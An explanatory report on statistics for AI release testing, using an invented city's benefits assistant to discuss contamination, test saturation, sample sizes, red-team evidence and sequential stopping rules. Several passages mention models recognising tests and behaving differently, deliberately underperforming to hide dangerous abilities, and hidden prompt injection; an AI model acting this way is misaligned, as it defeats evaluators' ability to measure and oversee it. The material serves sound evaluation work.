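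OpenAI can check the method by having a model rewrite replies in its own past conversations. If the reconstruction is faithful, the rewritten replies should break the rules about as often as the real ones did. The rates didn't always match for GPT-5.4, and in April OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and reported biases that were sometimes significant. It has mainly used the results to look for large increases in bad behaviour, and that seems to be about all the results can support.

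Protecting privacy can distort the test questions. OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details causes false alarms about fabricated facts. The invented city would have a worse problem if it blacked out every date, because residents often ask about dates. It could instead replace names and addresses with invented ones and shift all the dates in a message by the same number of days, as long as no date moves past a change in the rules.

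Before a first release, there are no user messages to sample. Last year's enquiries to the benefits office are the nearest substitute, but people write to a clerk differently from how they type into a chat box. The city could open the chat box for a month with clerks answering, while the assistant drafts replies that nobody sends. This will still yield too few real emergency messages, because the test needs thousands and only about 1,200 arrive in a year. The team will have to write variations on real messages, ask housing advisers whether these sound like frightened tenants, and report results for the real and invented messages separately.

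### Questions the model has seen before

A high score may reflect memory if the test questions were in the model's training data, a problem evaluators call contamination. GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of the attacks in one test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. OpenAI points out that the test came from the same data used to train the model, so the score doesn't show how the model would handle new attacks.

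The invented city's main concern should be that the supplier may have tuned the assistant on the questions and answers the benefits office publishes on the city's website. Many of these questions also turn up in residents' enquiries. To check, the team can take some of these enquiries and change the income or the household so that the right answer changes too. If the assistant does much worse on the altered enquiries, and clerks judge them no harder than the originals, it has probably memorised answers.

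Private or newly written questions give better protection. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST programme that grades models on exclusive data. The programme will begin with models that process images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. However, outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes. The questions also become less secret with each run, because they are sent to whichever company serves the model. The city should get that company's written promise not to keep them or train on them.

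Replacing the questions for every release limits leakage but makes releases harder to compare. GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 on April's version of HealthBench, better than GPT-5.4's 55.7. Readers can see this because OpenAI scored its older models again. GPT-5.4 had scored 62.6 on March's version, and comparing that score with GPT-5.5's would make the newer model look worse. Rescoring still doesn't show how the models would have compared on the old test, because the gap between two models can change with the version. GPT-5.4 trailed GPT-5.2 by less than a point in March and by five points in April.

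The invented city asks every release the same 400 frozen questions, solely to compare versions, and draws fresh questions for the verdict. If scores rise on the frozen questions but stay the same on the fresh ones, the frozen set has probably leaked. Clerks still have to update the frozen set's answer key whenever the benefit rules change.

### Too little effort and too easy a test

Weak elicitation is most dangerous when a criterion sets a maximum ability, such as how much a model may help someone make a weapon. If testers write a poor prompt or allow too little time for reasoning, a dangerous model can score below the limit and pass. In the city's entitlement test, the same mistakes would more likely fail a model that should pass.

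A team can guard against this by stating its effort in hours, prompts tried and computing budget, and by asking specialists who took no part in the test to try to get a higher score from the model on some of the items. If they raise the score noticeably within a few days, the team has measured only a lower bound on the model's ability. The network wants evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, and to state whether the model's safeguards were on. The protocol also needs a rule for refusals, because a model that declines to answer a dangerous question may well be able to answer it.

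A model may need a new test when it runs with a larger computing budget. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, is GPT-5.5 with extra computation running in parallel. OpenAI generally treats the results for one as good evidence about the other, but it tests the Pro setting separately where it thinks the extra computation could change the risk.

A test can also be saturated, meaning that it is so easy that all the best models score near the top and it no longer helps anyone choose between them. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* describes saturation as a regular event that forces researchers to keep writing harder tests. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI's recent models had saturated its standard test for disallowed content. OpenAI built the replacement around cases that its existing models handled badly. That makes the test harder, but it also favours new models. A new model that fails just as often,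 but on different questions, will score better than the models whose failures were used to build the test.

*GPT-5.4 Is a Substantial Upgrade*, a critical commentary, argues that some of OpenAI's newer tests are also saturated, including simulated conversations with difficult users. It gives just as little weight to scores above 99.9% on real traffic. This is a fair criticism of tests for ranking models, but a release review often needs to measure very low failure rates. The city's limit for missed emergencies, for example, corresponds to a score of 99.9%. Small gaps between scores near 100% can also mean large differences in failure rates. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.4 scored 97.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 93.7%, so the share of unsafe messages nearly tripled.

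The invented city can check whether its test is too easy by running it on an assistant it has deliberately broken, for instance by removing the eviction rules from the document store. If the broken assistant passes, the team needs harder questions or more of them. With results from many models, statisticians can also estimate each question's difficulty, as NIST did for 22 models on three benchmarks, and pick out the questions that nearly every model answers correctly.

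### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Alignment tests check whether a model acts as its developers intend, and OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that a model's ability to recognise them limits what they reveal about its behaviour outside the tests.

Evaluators search the transcripts for signs that the model recognised the test, especially in its written reasoning, where it may remark that a scenario seems artificial. A scanning program can search far more transcripts than people can read, and NIST has described how to build one through repeated rounds of design and validation. The network advises evaluators to check a scanner's findings against human labels and to report any recognition they observe alongside the test results. The number of cases they find is a minimum, because a model can recognise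 a test without mentioning it, and how to measure such cases is still an open research question.

Models' written reasoning may also be becoming a poorer guide to their behaviour. OpenAI found that, on average across its tests, GPT-5.4's behaviour was harder to infer from its reasoning than GPT-5's was, although it attributed part of the decline to how the tests scored certain cases. It reported a further decline from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

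Evaluators can also make tests more like real work, which gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, in which Astra set off about half as many high-severity warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks give better evidence than a contrived scenario would, but OpenAI's staff may ask for different things than its customers do.

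If a model may have recognised a test, how far a pass can be trusted depends on what the test measured. Recognising a test can't supply knowledge that a model lacks, so if the invented assistant gives the right appeal deadline, it has shown that it can do so. A pass on conduct is weaker evidence, because the model may have behaved well only because it was being tested. A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability is also weaker, because the model could have deliberately underperformed.

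Suppose the invented assistant misses none of 3,000 emergency messages. The team can then be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 0.1%, which meets the criterion. But the transcripts show that in 300 cases the model wrote that the message looked like a test. The other 2,700 support an upper limit of only 0.11%, so the result is inconclusive, and even that figure assumes the model treated all the remaining messages as real. The protocol should specify in advance that such transcripts don't count towards a pass, but that any missed emergency in them still counts as a miss.

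## How many trials a pass requires

Testing the invented city's emergency criterion, a miss rate under 0.1% at 95% confidence, takes thousands of messages even if the assistant never makes a mistake. The number comes from a short calculation that factories and auditors also use.

### Passing without a single failure

Suppose the assistant's true miss rate is 0.1%, just too high to pass. It handles any one message correctly with probability 0.999, and n messages in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ if the results are independent. It would get through 1,000 messages without a miss 37% of the time, and through 2,000 messages 14% of the time. At 2,995 messages, the chance drops below 5%. A team that requires 2,995 clean messages therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing an assistant whose miss rate is at or above the limit.

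For any failure rate p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Requiring this to be at most 0.05 gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

A pass requires 299 trials for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses the same formula to decide when software may read invoices and similar documents unsupervised. It gives 2,995 only as an illustration, since the tolerable rate depends on the work.

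When p is small, n is roughly 3 ÷ p, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and mostly use it in reverse. If none of n patients has a given side effect, the upper limit on its rate is about 3 ÷ n. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them had a liver problem, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. They expected about 16 cases anyway, so they also recruited a comparison group.

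The result is an upper limit that is easy to misread in either direction. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that drug companies that use it to assign a frequency can make a side effect nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is. The opposite mistake is to conclude that there is no risk because there were no failures. The usual formula for a margin of error encourages this mistake because it gives a margin of zero when there are no failures. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces warnings about such formulas through emergency medicine and reliability engineering.

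The invented city receives 2,995 emergency messages in two and a half years. The team should prepare more than that, because messages the model recognises as a test don't count towards a pass. If the team expects to exclude one in ten, it needs about 3,330.

If the assistant misses one of the 2,995, the upper limit rises to about 0.16% and the assistant doesn't pass. One to six misses are inconclusive, because an assistant whose true rate is exactly 0.1% would miss six or more about 8% of the time. It takes at least seven misses to show, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is above 0.1%.

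### The risk of failing a good assistant

The zero-failure rule often fails good systems. An assistant that misses only 0.02% of emergencies, a fifth of the limit, has only about a 55% chance of getting through 2,995 messages without a miss. To have a 95% chance of passing, it could miss no more than one message in 58,000.

The team can make the test fairer by allowing misses, but it then needs more messages to keep out bad assistants. It needs about 4,740 messages if it allows one miss and about 7,750 if it allows three.

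| True miss rate | Chance of passing: 2,995 messages, no misses | 4,740 messages, at most one miss | 7,750 messages, at most three misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 74% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.02% | 55% | 75% | 93% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 31% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

An operating characteristic curve plots one of these columns, with the true rate on the horizontal axis and the chance of passing on the vertical axis. For an ideal test, the curve would drop straight down at the limit, with every system below the limit passing and every system above it failing. More trials make a real curve steeper. The curve is worth drawing before anyone runs the test, because it shows the developer how low the true rate must be for the system to have a reasonable chance of passing.

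One miss in 4,740 messages supports the same upper limit on the miss rate as none in 2,995, and the larger test gives the team a failure to study. Councillors may still dislike a rule that can pass an assistant after it has missed an emergency. The invented city also doubts that its housing advisers can write many more than 3,300 convincing messages, so it keeps the zero-failure rule and accepts that it may hold back a good assistant.

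### Factory inspectors and auditors

A factory that buys a large batch of parts faces the same problem, since it can't test every part. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, defines a plan by how many parts to inspect and how many defective ones to tolerate. The example in NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* inspects 52 parts and tolerates up to three defective ones. By the binomial formula, a factory using this plan would accept 74% of batches in which 5% of the parts are defective, and 22% of those in which 10% are.

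The invented city's entitlement criterion needs a plan of this kind. To meet it, the team can ask 600 questions and pass the assistant if it gets at most six wrong. An assistant with the unacceptable error rate of 2% would pass 4.4% of the time, and one with the acceptable rate of 0.5% would fail 3.3% of the time.

A narrower gap between the two rates requires many more questions. If the council had called 1% unacceptable instead of 2%, the team would need roughly 3,100. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* recommends drawing the curves so that whoever pays for the test can see how much a tighter requirement would cost.

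Auditors check whether staff follow a control, such as having a manager approve each invoice. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2024), which sets out how to audit US federal agencies, lets an auditor rely on a control after 45 randomly chosen items without a deviation, 78 with one or 105 with two. Each of these results gives 90% confidence that the deviation rate is no higher than the tolerable rate of 5%. GAO accepts 90% because auditors usually gather other evidence about the same control. A review team could use the same reasoning for a hazard that it also covers by inspection, but it would have to make that case before the test.

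Two more of GAO's rules carry over to AI testing. If an auditor can't examine a selected item, such as one with missing paperwork, and can't check it another way, it counts as a deviation. The invented city similarly treats replies that never arrive in the emergency test. The manual also forbids auditors to add items to a failed sample and then read the result off the same table. If the city's team responded to one miss in 2,995 messages by extending the test to 4,740, its chance of passing an assistant whose true miss rate is at the limit would rise from 5% to nearly 8%. This is one example of the general problem with looking at results early.

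### When trials count for less than one

The formula assumes independent trials, but test writers often break this assumption. Suppose the invented city's team takes 300 real emergency messages and writes nine variations on each, for a total of 3,000 messages. If the assistant always handles a message and its variations the same way, the team has effectively run only 300 trials. Passing them all then supports a limit of 1%, which is ten times too high.

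Usually the overlap is only partial. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a correction from survey research that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 3,000 messages carry about as much information as 1,580 independent ones. Kaur calls this an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for the final figures. A run with no failures provides no data on whether failures cluster, so the team has to estimate the correlation from a weaker version of the assistant or assume a cautious value.

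Putting one prompt to a model several times creates the same problem. Kaur's example is the 2023 report by the AI developer Anthropic on its model Claude 2. Testers gave the model 328 harmful prompts, collected five replies to each, and reported that four prompts had led to a reply worse than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to such a reply. Users receive individual replies, but readers can't calculate the share of replies that were bad because the report doesn't give their number among the 1,640 collected. For one of the four prompts, about half the replies were bad.

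An overall miss rate can hide poor results in one language, just as it can hide poor results on urgent questions. Suppose 5% of the invented city's emergency messages are in Somali, and the assistant misses 1% of those but none of the others. The overall miss rate is 0.05%, which meets the criterion, but the rate for Somali speakers is ten times the limit. A random draw of 2,995 messages would include about 150 in Somali, and the assistant would have a 22% chance of missing none of them. If it missed none, the team could conclude only that the miss rate for Somali speakers was below about 2%.

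Auditors deal with this by drawing a separate sample at each office that runs its own controls. To show a miss rate below 0.1% in each of four languages, the invented city would need 2,995 messages in each, which it can't get. It could instead set a looser limit of 1% for each language, which requires 299 messages in each, and keep the 0.1% limit for the overall rate. Since the assistant must pass in all four languages, one that exceeds the limit in any of them has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the city also wants to state with 95% confidence that all four limits hold at once, it can divide the 5% among them, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes for software with several gates. Each language then needs 437 messages.

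None of these corrections helps if the test messages differ from real ones. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that people had put to chatbots. The prompts in the test sets were over three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. A system that never fails on these sets could therefore still fail often in ordinary use. The sets may still be good tests of deliberate attacks, which may well look different from ordinary use.

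### How much a clean result should change a belief

A pass at 95% confidence doesn't mean that the assistant is 95% likely to be good enough. That probability also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test. Kaur measures what the test itself contributes by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is too dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way. For a clean run of n trials, the ratio is:

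[(1 − dangerous rate) ÷ (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ

Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the dangerous one, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at the dangerous rate as at the acceptable one. Someone who thought beforehand that the two rates were equally likely should still give the dangerous rate a probability of 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same clean run lowers that probability to about 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the invented city's 2,995 clean messages would lower it to 18%.

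Under Kaur's rule, the ratio must be at most 1 ÷ (L × O), where L is how many times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a good one, and O is the starting odds that the model is dangerous. If a bad release is 100 times worse and the starting odds are even, the ratio must be at most 0.01. Meeting that limit takes 915 clean trials at a dangerous rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

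A limit on the number of trials therefore sets the lowest rate that a clean test can address. With at most 100,000 independent trials and a required ratio of 0.01, that rate is about one in 11,000. If halving the odds is enough, it is about one in 72,000. For dangers rarer than this, Kaur argues that evaluators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has reliable figures for how often models give such help.

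The ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption about cost. A developer with automatic grading could run a million prompts and lower the line tenfold, but only if it could write a million independent prompts. The line also depends on how failure is defined. A stricter grader that counts borderline replies will find more failures, so an affordable test can provide evidence about their rate, but that rate differs from the rate of serious failures alone.

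Kaur examined eight existing test sets, with between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven have at least the 299 items needed to test for a 1% failure rate, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would get through AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time. This comparison considers only size, and two of the sets don't measure harmful replies, since one counts unnecessary refusals and the other is a multiple-choice quiz. Comparing two models, such as a new release and the previous one, takes even more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a team needs about 3,679 prompts for each model.

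Kaur also reports that a clean run can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. With 520 prompts and a dangerous rate of 1%, a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful reply. A model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful replies, so producing only one also points towards the lower, safer rate. By Kaur's formulas, a clean run outweighs a failure that points towards danger only when the dangerous rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Below that range the failure counts for more, and at 0.01% it carries 26 times as much evidence as the clean run.

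The same ratio can be used for red teaming, where Kaur's argument has the most practical value. Developers often report an attack method's success rate, but a failed attack is informative only if the method succeeds much more often against dangerous models than against acceptable ones. Suppose an expert's attack would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attack then reduces the odds of danger ninefold, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed set on which dangerous models fail 0.1% of the time and acceptable models 0.05%. If the attack would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, even five failed attempts reduce the odds less than eightfold. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, since few developers have measured such rates.

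To measure the first percentage, testers need a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks on them succeed. The second percentage is harder to measure, because testers would have to know that a model was acceptable. Testers must also count whole attacks. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has made one attempt. For a second attempt, a different person has to start over without the first expert's notes.

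Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the failure rates in the examples are assumed. The limits hold for approximately independent trials, and Kaur leaves open whether attacks that adapt to a model's replies can find rare failures more efficiently.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft engineers met this limit much earlier. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take for a system that may fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion. The first failure would take over a million years to appear on average with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

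According to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), an observer who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing can reasonably give it even odds of failing within the next 1,000. To give it even odds of running for a billion hours without failing, the observer would first have to see a billion failure-free hours.

Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first and the rest are harder and harder to find. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault. For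 the invented assistant, a change to the system prompt could alter any reply, so the team should restart its count of clean messages after each change.

Another idea is to have several programs check each other, but this helps less when they fail on the same inputs. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone. The invented city could add a second language model to catch emergencies that the first one misses, but both may well miss a vague message from a frightened tenant, so the team would have to test the pair as one system.

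Testing takes less time for systems that people use rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program handles one input a day and testers can run it ten times a second, it would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach the aircraft standard. The benefits assistant is closer to this case, since a computer can send it a year's worth of emergency messages within hours, although writing and grading the messages takes far longer.

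In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisit their earlier argument and agree that cheap computing allows much larger simulated tests. They add that doubts about the test equipment, and about whatever judges the answers, then matter more. If the grader in the city's test overlooks one missed emergency in five, 2,995 apparently clean messages support a limit of 0.125% instead of 0.1%. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the view, often attributed to them, that no software can be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 uses. The lowest failure rate that can be shown depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford.

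Engineers who can't test software to the required level rely partly on how it was built. The international standard for aircraft software prescribes good practice but gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice doesn't establish a failure rate. Even if a method has produced ten successful systems in a row, someone with no other information should allow a one-in-twelve chance that the next will fall short. Mathematical proofs help with small, well-understood functions, but they apply to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real world.

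The more convincing approach is to design the surrounding system so that safety doesn't depend on almost perfect software. Under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, assessors could never assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection also had to have a separate safety mechanism. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping such mechanisms simple and separate from the main system, and changing trusted designs in small steps.

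The emergency number at the top of the invented city's page is a mechanism of this kind, because it appears whether or not the assistant recognises an emergency. Suppose one resident in five overlooks the number and the assistant misses 0.1% of emergencies. If the two failures are independent, 0.02% of people in danger go without directions. The share could be higher, because someone too distressed to write a clear message may also overlook the number.

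## Ending a test early without distorting the result

If the first 150 of 600 planned answers in the invented city's entitlement test contain no errors, someone will ask why the clerks should spend another week grading the rest. They have to finish if the sample size is fixed, but statisticians have several methods for ending a test early at a known risk of error. Researchers applied some of these methods to AI models in 2026.

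### What goes wrong when testers peek

Many statistical tests start from a hypothesis that the tester hopes to reject, for instance that a new drug makes no difference. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. A 5% test rejects the hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so if the drug makes no difference, the test will still reject the hypothesis 5% of the time.

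A p-value threshold of 0.05 gives a 5% false-positive rate only if testers look at the data once. If they look repeatedly and stop the first time the p-value drops below 0.05, the rate rises to 8.3% with two equally spaced looks, 14.2% with five and 19.3% with ten, according to Zhang in *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials*. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives 37.4% for 100 looks and 53% for 1,000. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), written for companies that compare two versions of a website, warns that the rate can reach 100% with unlimited data.

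Repeatedly checking the results and stopping at the first significant difference raises the false positive rate. The measured difference fluctuates as data come in, so each check is another chance to find it unusually large, and a tester who stops then misses later data that might have shown it shrinking. The rate rises more slowly than it would with separate tests on fresh data, because each check includes all the earlier data. Ten separate tests at the 5% significance level would give at least one false positive 40% of the time.

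A release review starts from the hypothesis that the system is unacceptable, so a false positive means passing a system that should fail. Suppose the invented city's team calculates the 95% upper limit on the error rate after every answer, and passes the assistant as soon as the limit drops below 2%. That can happen after 149 answers if none is wrong, after 236 if one is wrong, and so on up to 523 if five are wrong. An assistant whose true error rate is 2% would pass at one of these points about 13% of the time, although each calculation on its own has only a 5% risk of a false pass.

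Peeking leaves no trace in the data. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that readers can spot the problem only if they know how the researchers collected their data, and that the researchers may not realise there is a problem. In *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, Ludbrook reports that laboratory scientists are surprised when he criticises them for peeking.

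### Wald's test, one answer at a time

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test for quality control. It saved many observations by letting testers check the results after every item. The test keeps a running score of how well the results fit each of two hypotheses. For the city's entitlement criterion, these are an acceptable error rate of 0.5% and an unacceptable one of 2%, with a 5% risk of failing a system at the acceptable rate and a 5% risk of passing one at the unacceptable rate.

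The score starts at zero. A wrong answer is four times as likely from a 2% assistant as from a 0.5% one, so it adds the logarithm of four. A right answer is slightly less likely from the 2% assistant, so it takes a little away:

wrong answer: ln(0.02 ÷ 0.005) = +1.386

right answer: ln(0.98 ÷ 0.995) = −0.0152

limits: ±ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) = ±2.944

The assistant passes when the score falls to −2.944 and fails when it rises to +2.944. At either limit, the results are 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Between the limits, the team asks another question.

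With no errors, the assistant passes after 194 answers. Each wrong answer postpones the pass, because it takes about 91 right answers to cancel it. Two wrong answers can never be enough for a fail, but three among the first 82 are. Here is an invented run with errors at questions 60 and 210:

| Questions asked | Wrong so far | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 59 | 0 | −0.896 | Continue |
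| 60 | 1 | +0.490 | Continue |
| 209 | 1 | −1.773 | Continue |
| 210 | 2 | −0.387 | Continue |
| 378 | 2 | −2.939 | Continue |
| 379 | 2 | −2.954 | Pass |

The smallest fixed plan that keeps both risks within 5% uses 523 questions and allows five wrong answers. The plan of 600 questions with six wrong answers allowed makes both risks slightly lower. Wald's test uses about 340 questions on average if the assistant's true error rate is 0.5%, and about 250 if it is 2%. The test's limits are approximations. For this criterion, the actual risk of a false pass is about 5.1%, and the risk of a false fail is only about 3%, because a wrong answer usually moves the score well past the upper limit.

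The test saves almost no questions when the true error rate lies between the two hypothesized rates. At an error rate of 1.1%, the score has no tendency to rise or fall, the test takes about 490 questions on average, and some runs exceed 1,000. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this as a reason Wald's test never became common in medicine. It says the test would run forever in such cases, but in fact the test always ends eventually. Because nobody can predict when, a team that uses it should set a maximum number of questions.

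Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on how much work the grading takes. If a program grades the replies, 523 of them may take only minutes, and a fixed plan is easier to explain and audit. The invented city pays clerks to grade every answer, so saving a third of the work matters.

### A few planned looks

Doctors can rarely look after every patient, since each result may take months. In a group sequential design, they instead plan a small number of looks and apply a stricter limit at each, chosen so that the false-positive rate over all the looks together is 5%. The two best-known sets of limits come from Stuart Pocock, who used the same limit every time, and from Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, whose limits start out extremely strict and loosen later. Zhang gives the p-values at which a trial with five equally spaced looks may stop:

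| | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 |
| Look 2 | 0.0158 | 0.00125 |
| Look 3 | 0.0158 | 0.00843 |
| Look 4 | 0.0158 | 0.0225 |
| Look 5 | 0.0158 | 0.0413 |
| Largest sample, compared with a single-look trial | 1.21 times | 1.03 times |
| Average sample if the treatment works as hoped | 0.68 times | 0.75 times |

The sample sizes are for trials with a 90% chance of detecting the hoped-for effect. Pocock's limits reduce the sample size more when a treatment works, but most trials use something closer to O'Brien and Fleming's. Zhang's reasons for this preference are that early data tend to be less reliable, that most trials don't find an effect, and that researchers dislike reporting a final p-value of 0.03 as not significant.

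Both designs require researchers to set the number and timing of the looks in advance. Alpha spending, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, relaxes this. Researchers decide beforehand how much of alpha, the permitted false-positive rate, they may have used by the time they have any given share of the data. If they planned to look after collecting a third of the data but don't meet until they have 38%, they recalculate the limits. *Sequential Analysis* adds the condition that the results so far must not influence the decision to look.

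Published limits like these assume results that follow a bell curve, which doesn't suit a test with only a handful of errors, so the invented city would have to use the binomial formula. Under one workable plan, the assistant passes after 300 questions if at most one answer is wrong. Otherwise the test continues to 610 questions, and the assistant passes if at most six answers are wrong in total. The risk of a false pass is 4.9%, and an assistant with a true error rate of 0.5% has a 56% chance of passing after the first 300 questions. The maximum length of the test rises from 523 questions to 610.

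### Who sees the interim results

Large clinical trials usually have interim results reviewed by an independent data monitoring committee, a group of doctors, statisticians and ethicists with no stake in the outcome. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes an arrangement in which the committee and one statistician see the interim results, and the researchers running the trial receive only a recommendation. The stopping limits guide the committee but don't bind it, because it also has to consider side effects, data quality and findings from other trials.

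A Brazilian trial of thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a blood clot from the brain after a stroke, is an example. The researchers planned to enrol 690 patients and to check the results when a quarter, half and three quarters of them had completed 90 days of follow-up. At the first check, with 174 patients, the odds of a less disabled outcome were 2.24 times as high with the procedure as without it. The p-value was 0.004, below the limit of 0.0125, and the researchers stopped enrolling on the advice of the committee and the trial's steering group. By then 221 patients had enrolled, and the odds ratio for all of them was 2.28.

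Trials that stop early for success tend to exaggerate the benefit, because a trial is most likely to cross its stopping limit when chance has pushed the results upwards. The Brazilian estimate barely moved, but this is a weak check because only 47 patients were added. PANDA's *Group Sequential Design (GSD)* recommends reading about a trial of the COVID-19 drug sabizabulin, which had one planned look at 150 patients, to understand the risks and complexities of stopping early. According to *Sequential Analysis*, the bias largely cancels out when researchers pool many trials, because those that stop early are small and get less weight.

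A release review produces only one result, so no other results offset the bias from stopping early. Under Wald's test, a hypothetical assistant that gets 0.5% of answers wrong has a 38% chance of passing by getting the first 194 answers right, and the report would then show an error rate of zero. The verdict would be sound, but a councillor who read the zero as an estimate would expect no wrong answers a month instead of ten. The report should give the verdict, the stopping rule and an interval that allows for early stopping. If the city needs a good estimate of the error rate, for example to decide how many staff will correct mistakes, it should test a full sample of fixed size.

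The limits for stopping a test early can be less strict for signs of harm than for signs of benefit. The protocol in *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, for a study of chloroquine and other drugs, measures the strength of evidence in standard errors. For harm, it sets a limit of about 2.4 at every look. For benefit, it requires 4.33 at the first look and 2.96 at the second. It explains the difference by saying that the study wasn't meant to prove harm definitively. A review team could likewise accept weaker evidence for ending a test with a fail than with a pass. This would fail more good assistants, so the review's protocol should state that risk too.

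The committee's independence is also worth copying. If the company that supplies the invented assistant can watch the score, it can press to stop the test when the score is good or ask for another batch when it is bad. The council's auditor could keep the running score and tell everyone else only whether to continue.

### Betting against the hypothesis

All these methods require some plan for when to look. E-processes don't, and the easiest way to understand them is as a bet. The tester starts with one unit of play money and bets, before each answer, against the hypothesis that the assistant is unacceptable. The odds must be fair if the hypothesis is true. For the entitlement criterion, a right answer could multiply the money by 0.995 ÷ 0.98, or 1.0153, and a wrong answer by 0.005 ÷ 0.02, or 0.25. If the true error rate is exactly 2%, the bet gains nothing on average:

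0.98 × 1.0153 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1

If the rate is above 2%, the tester loses money on average, so a large gain is evidence that the hypothesis is false. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that someone who starts a fair game with one unit and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever holding 20 units, however long the game lasts. For any permitted error rate α, the threshold is 1/α units. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses the same threshold to rank language models by quality.

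Unplanned stopping is safe because Ville's result controls the risk at every moment at once, whereas an ordinary test controls it only at one chosen moment. The guarantee therefore holds no matter when the tester looks or why the test ends. Statisticians call such methods anytime-valid. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that they need neither a sample size fixed in advance nor an alpha-spending schedule.

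In the invented test, the money passes 20 after 198 right answers in a row, four more than Wald's test needs. With errors at questions 60 and 210, the assistant passes at question 382, compared with 379 in Wald's test. The results are close because a bet built this way is Wald's test with one of the two limits left out, as *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains. To be able to fail the assistant as well, the team runs a second bet against the hypothesis that the error rate is 0.5%.

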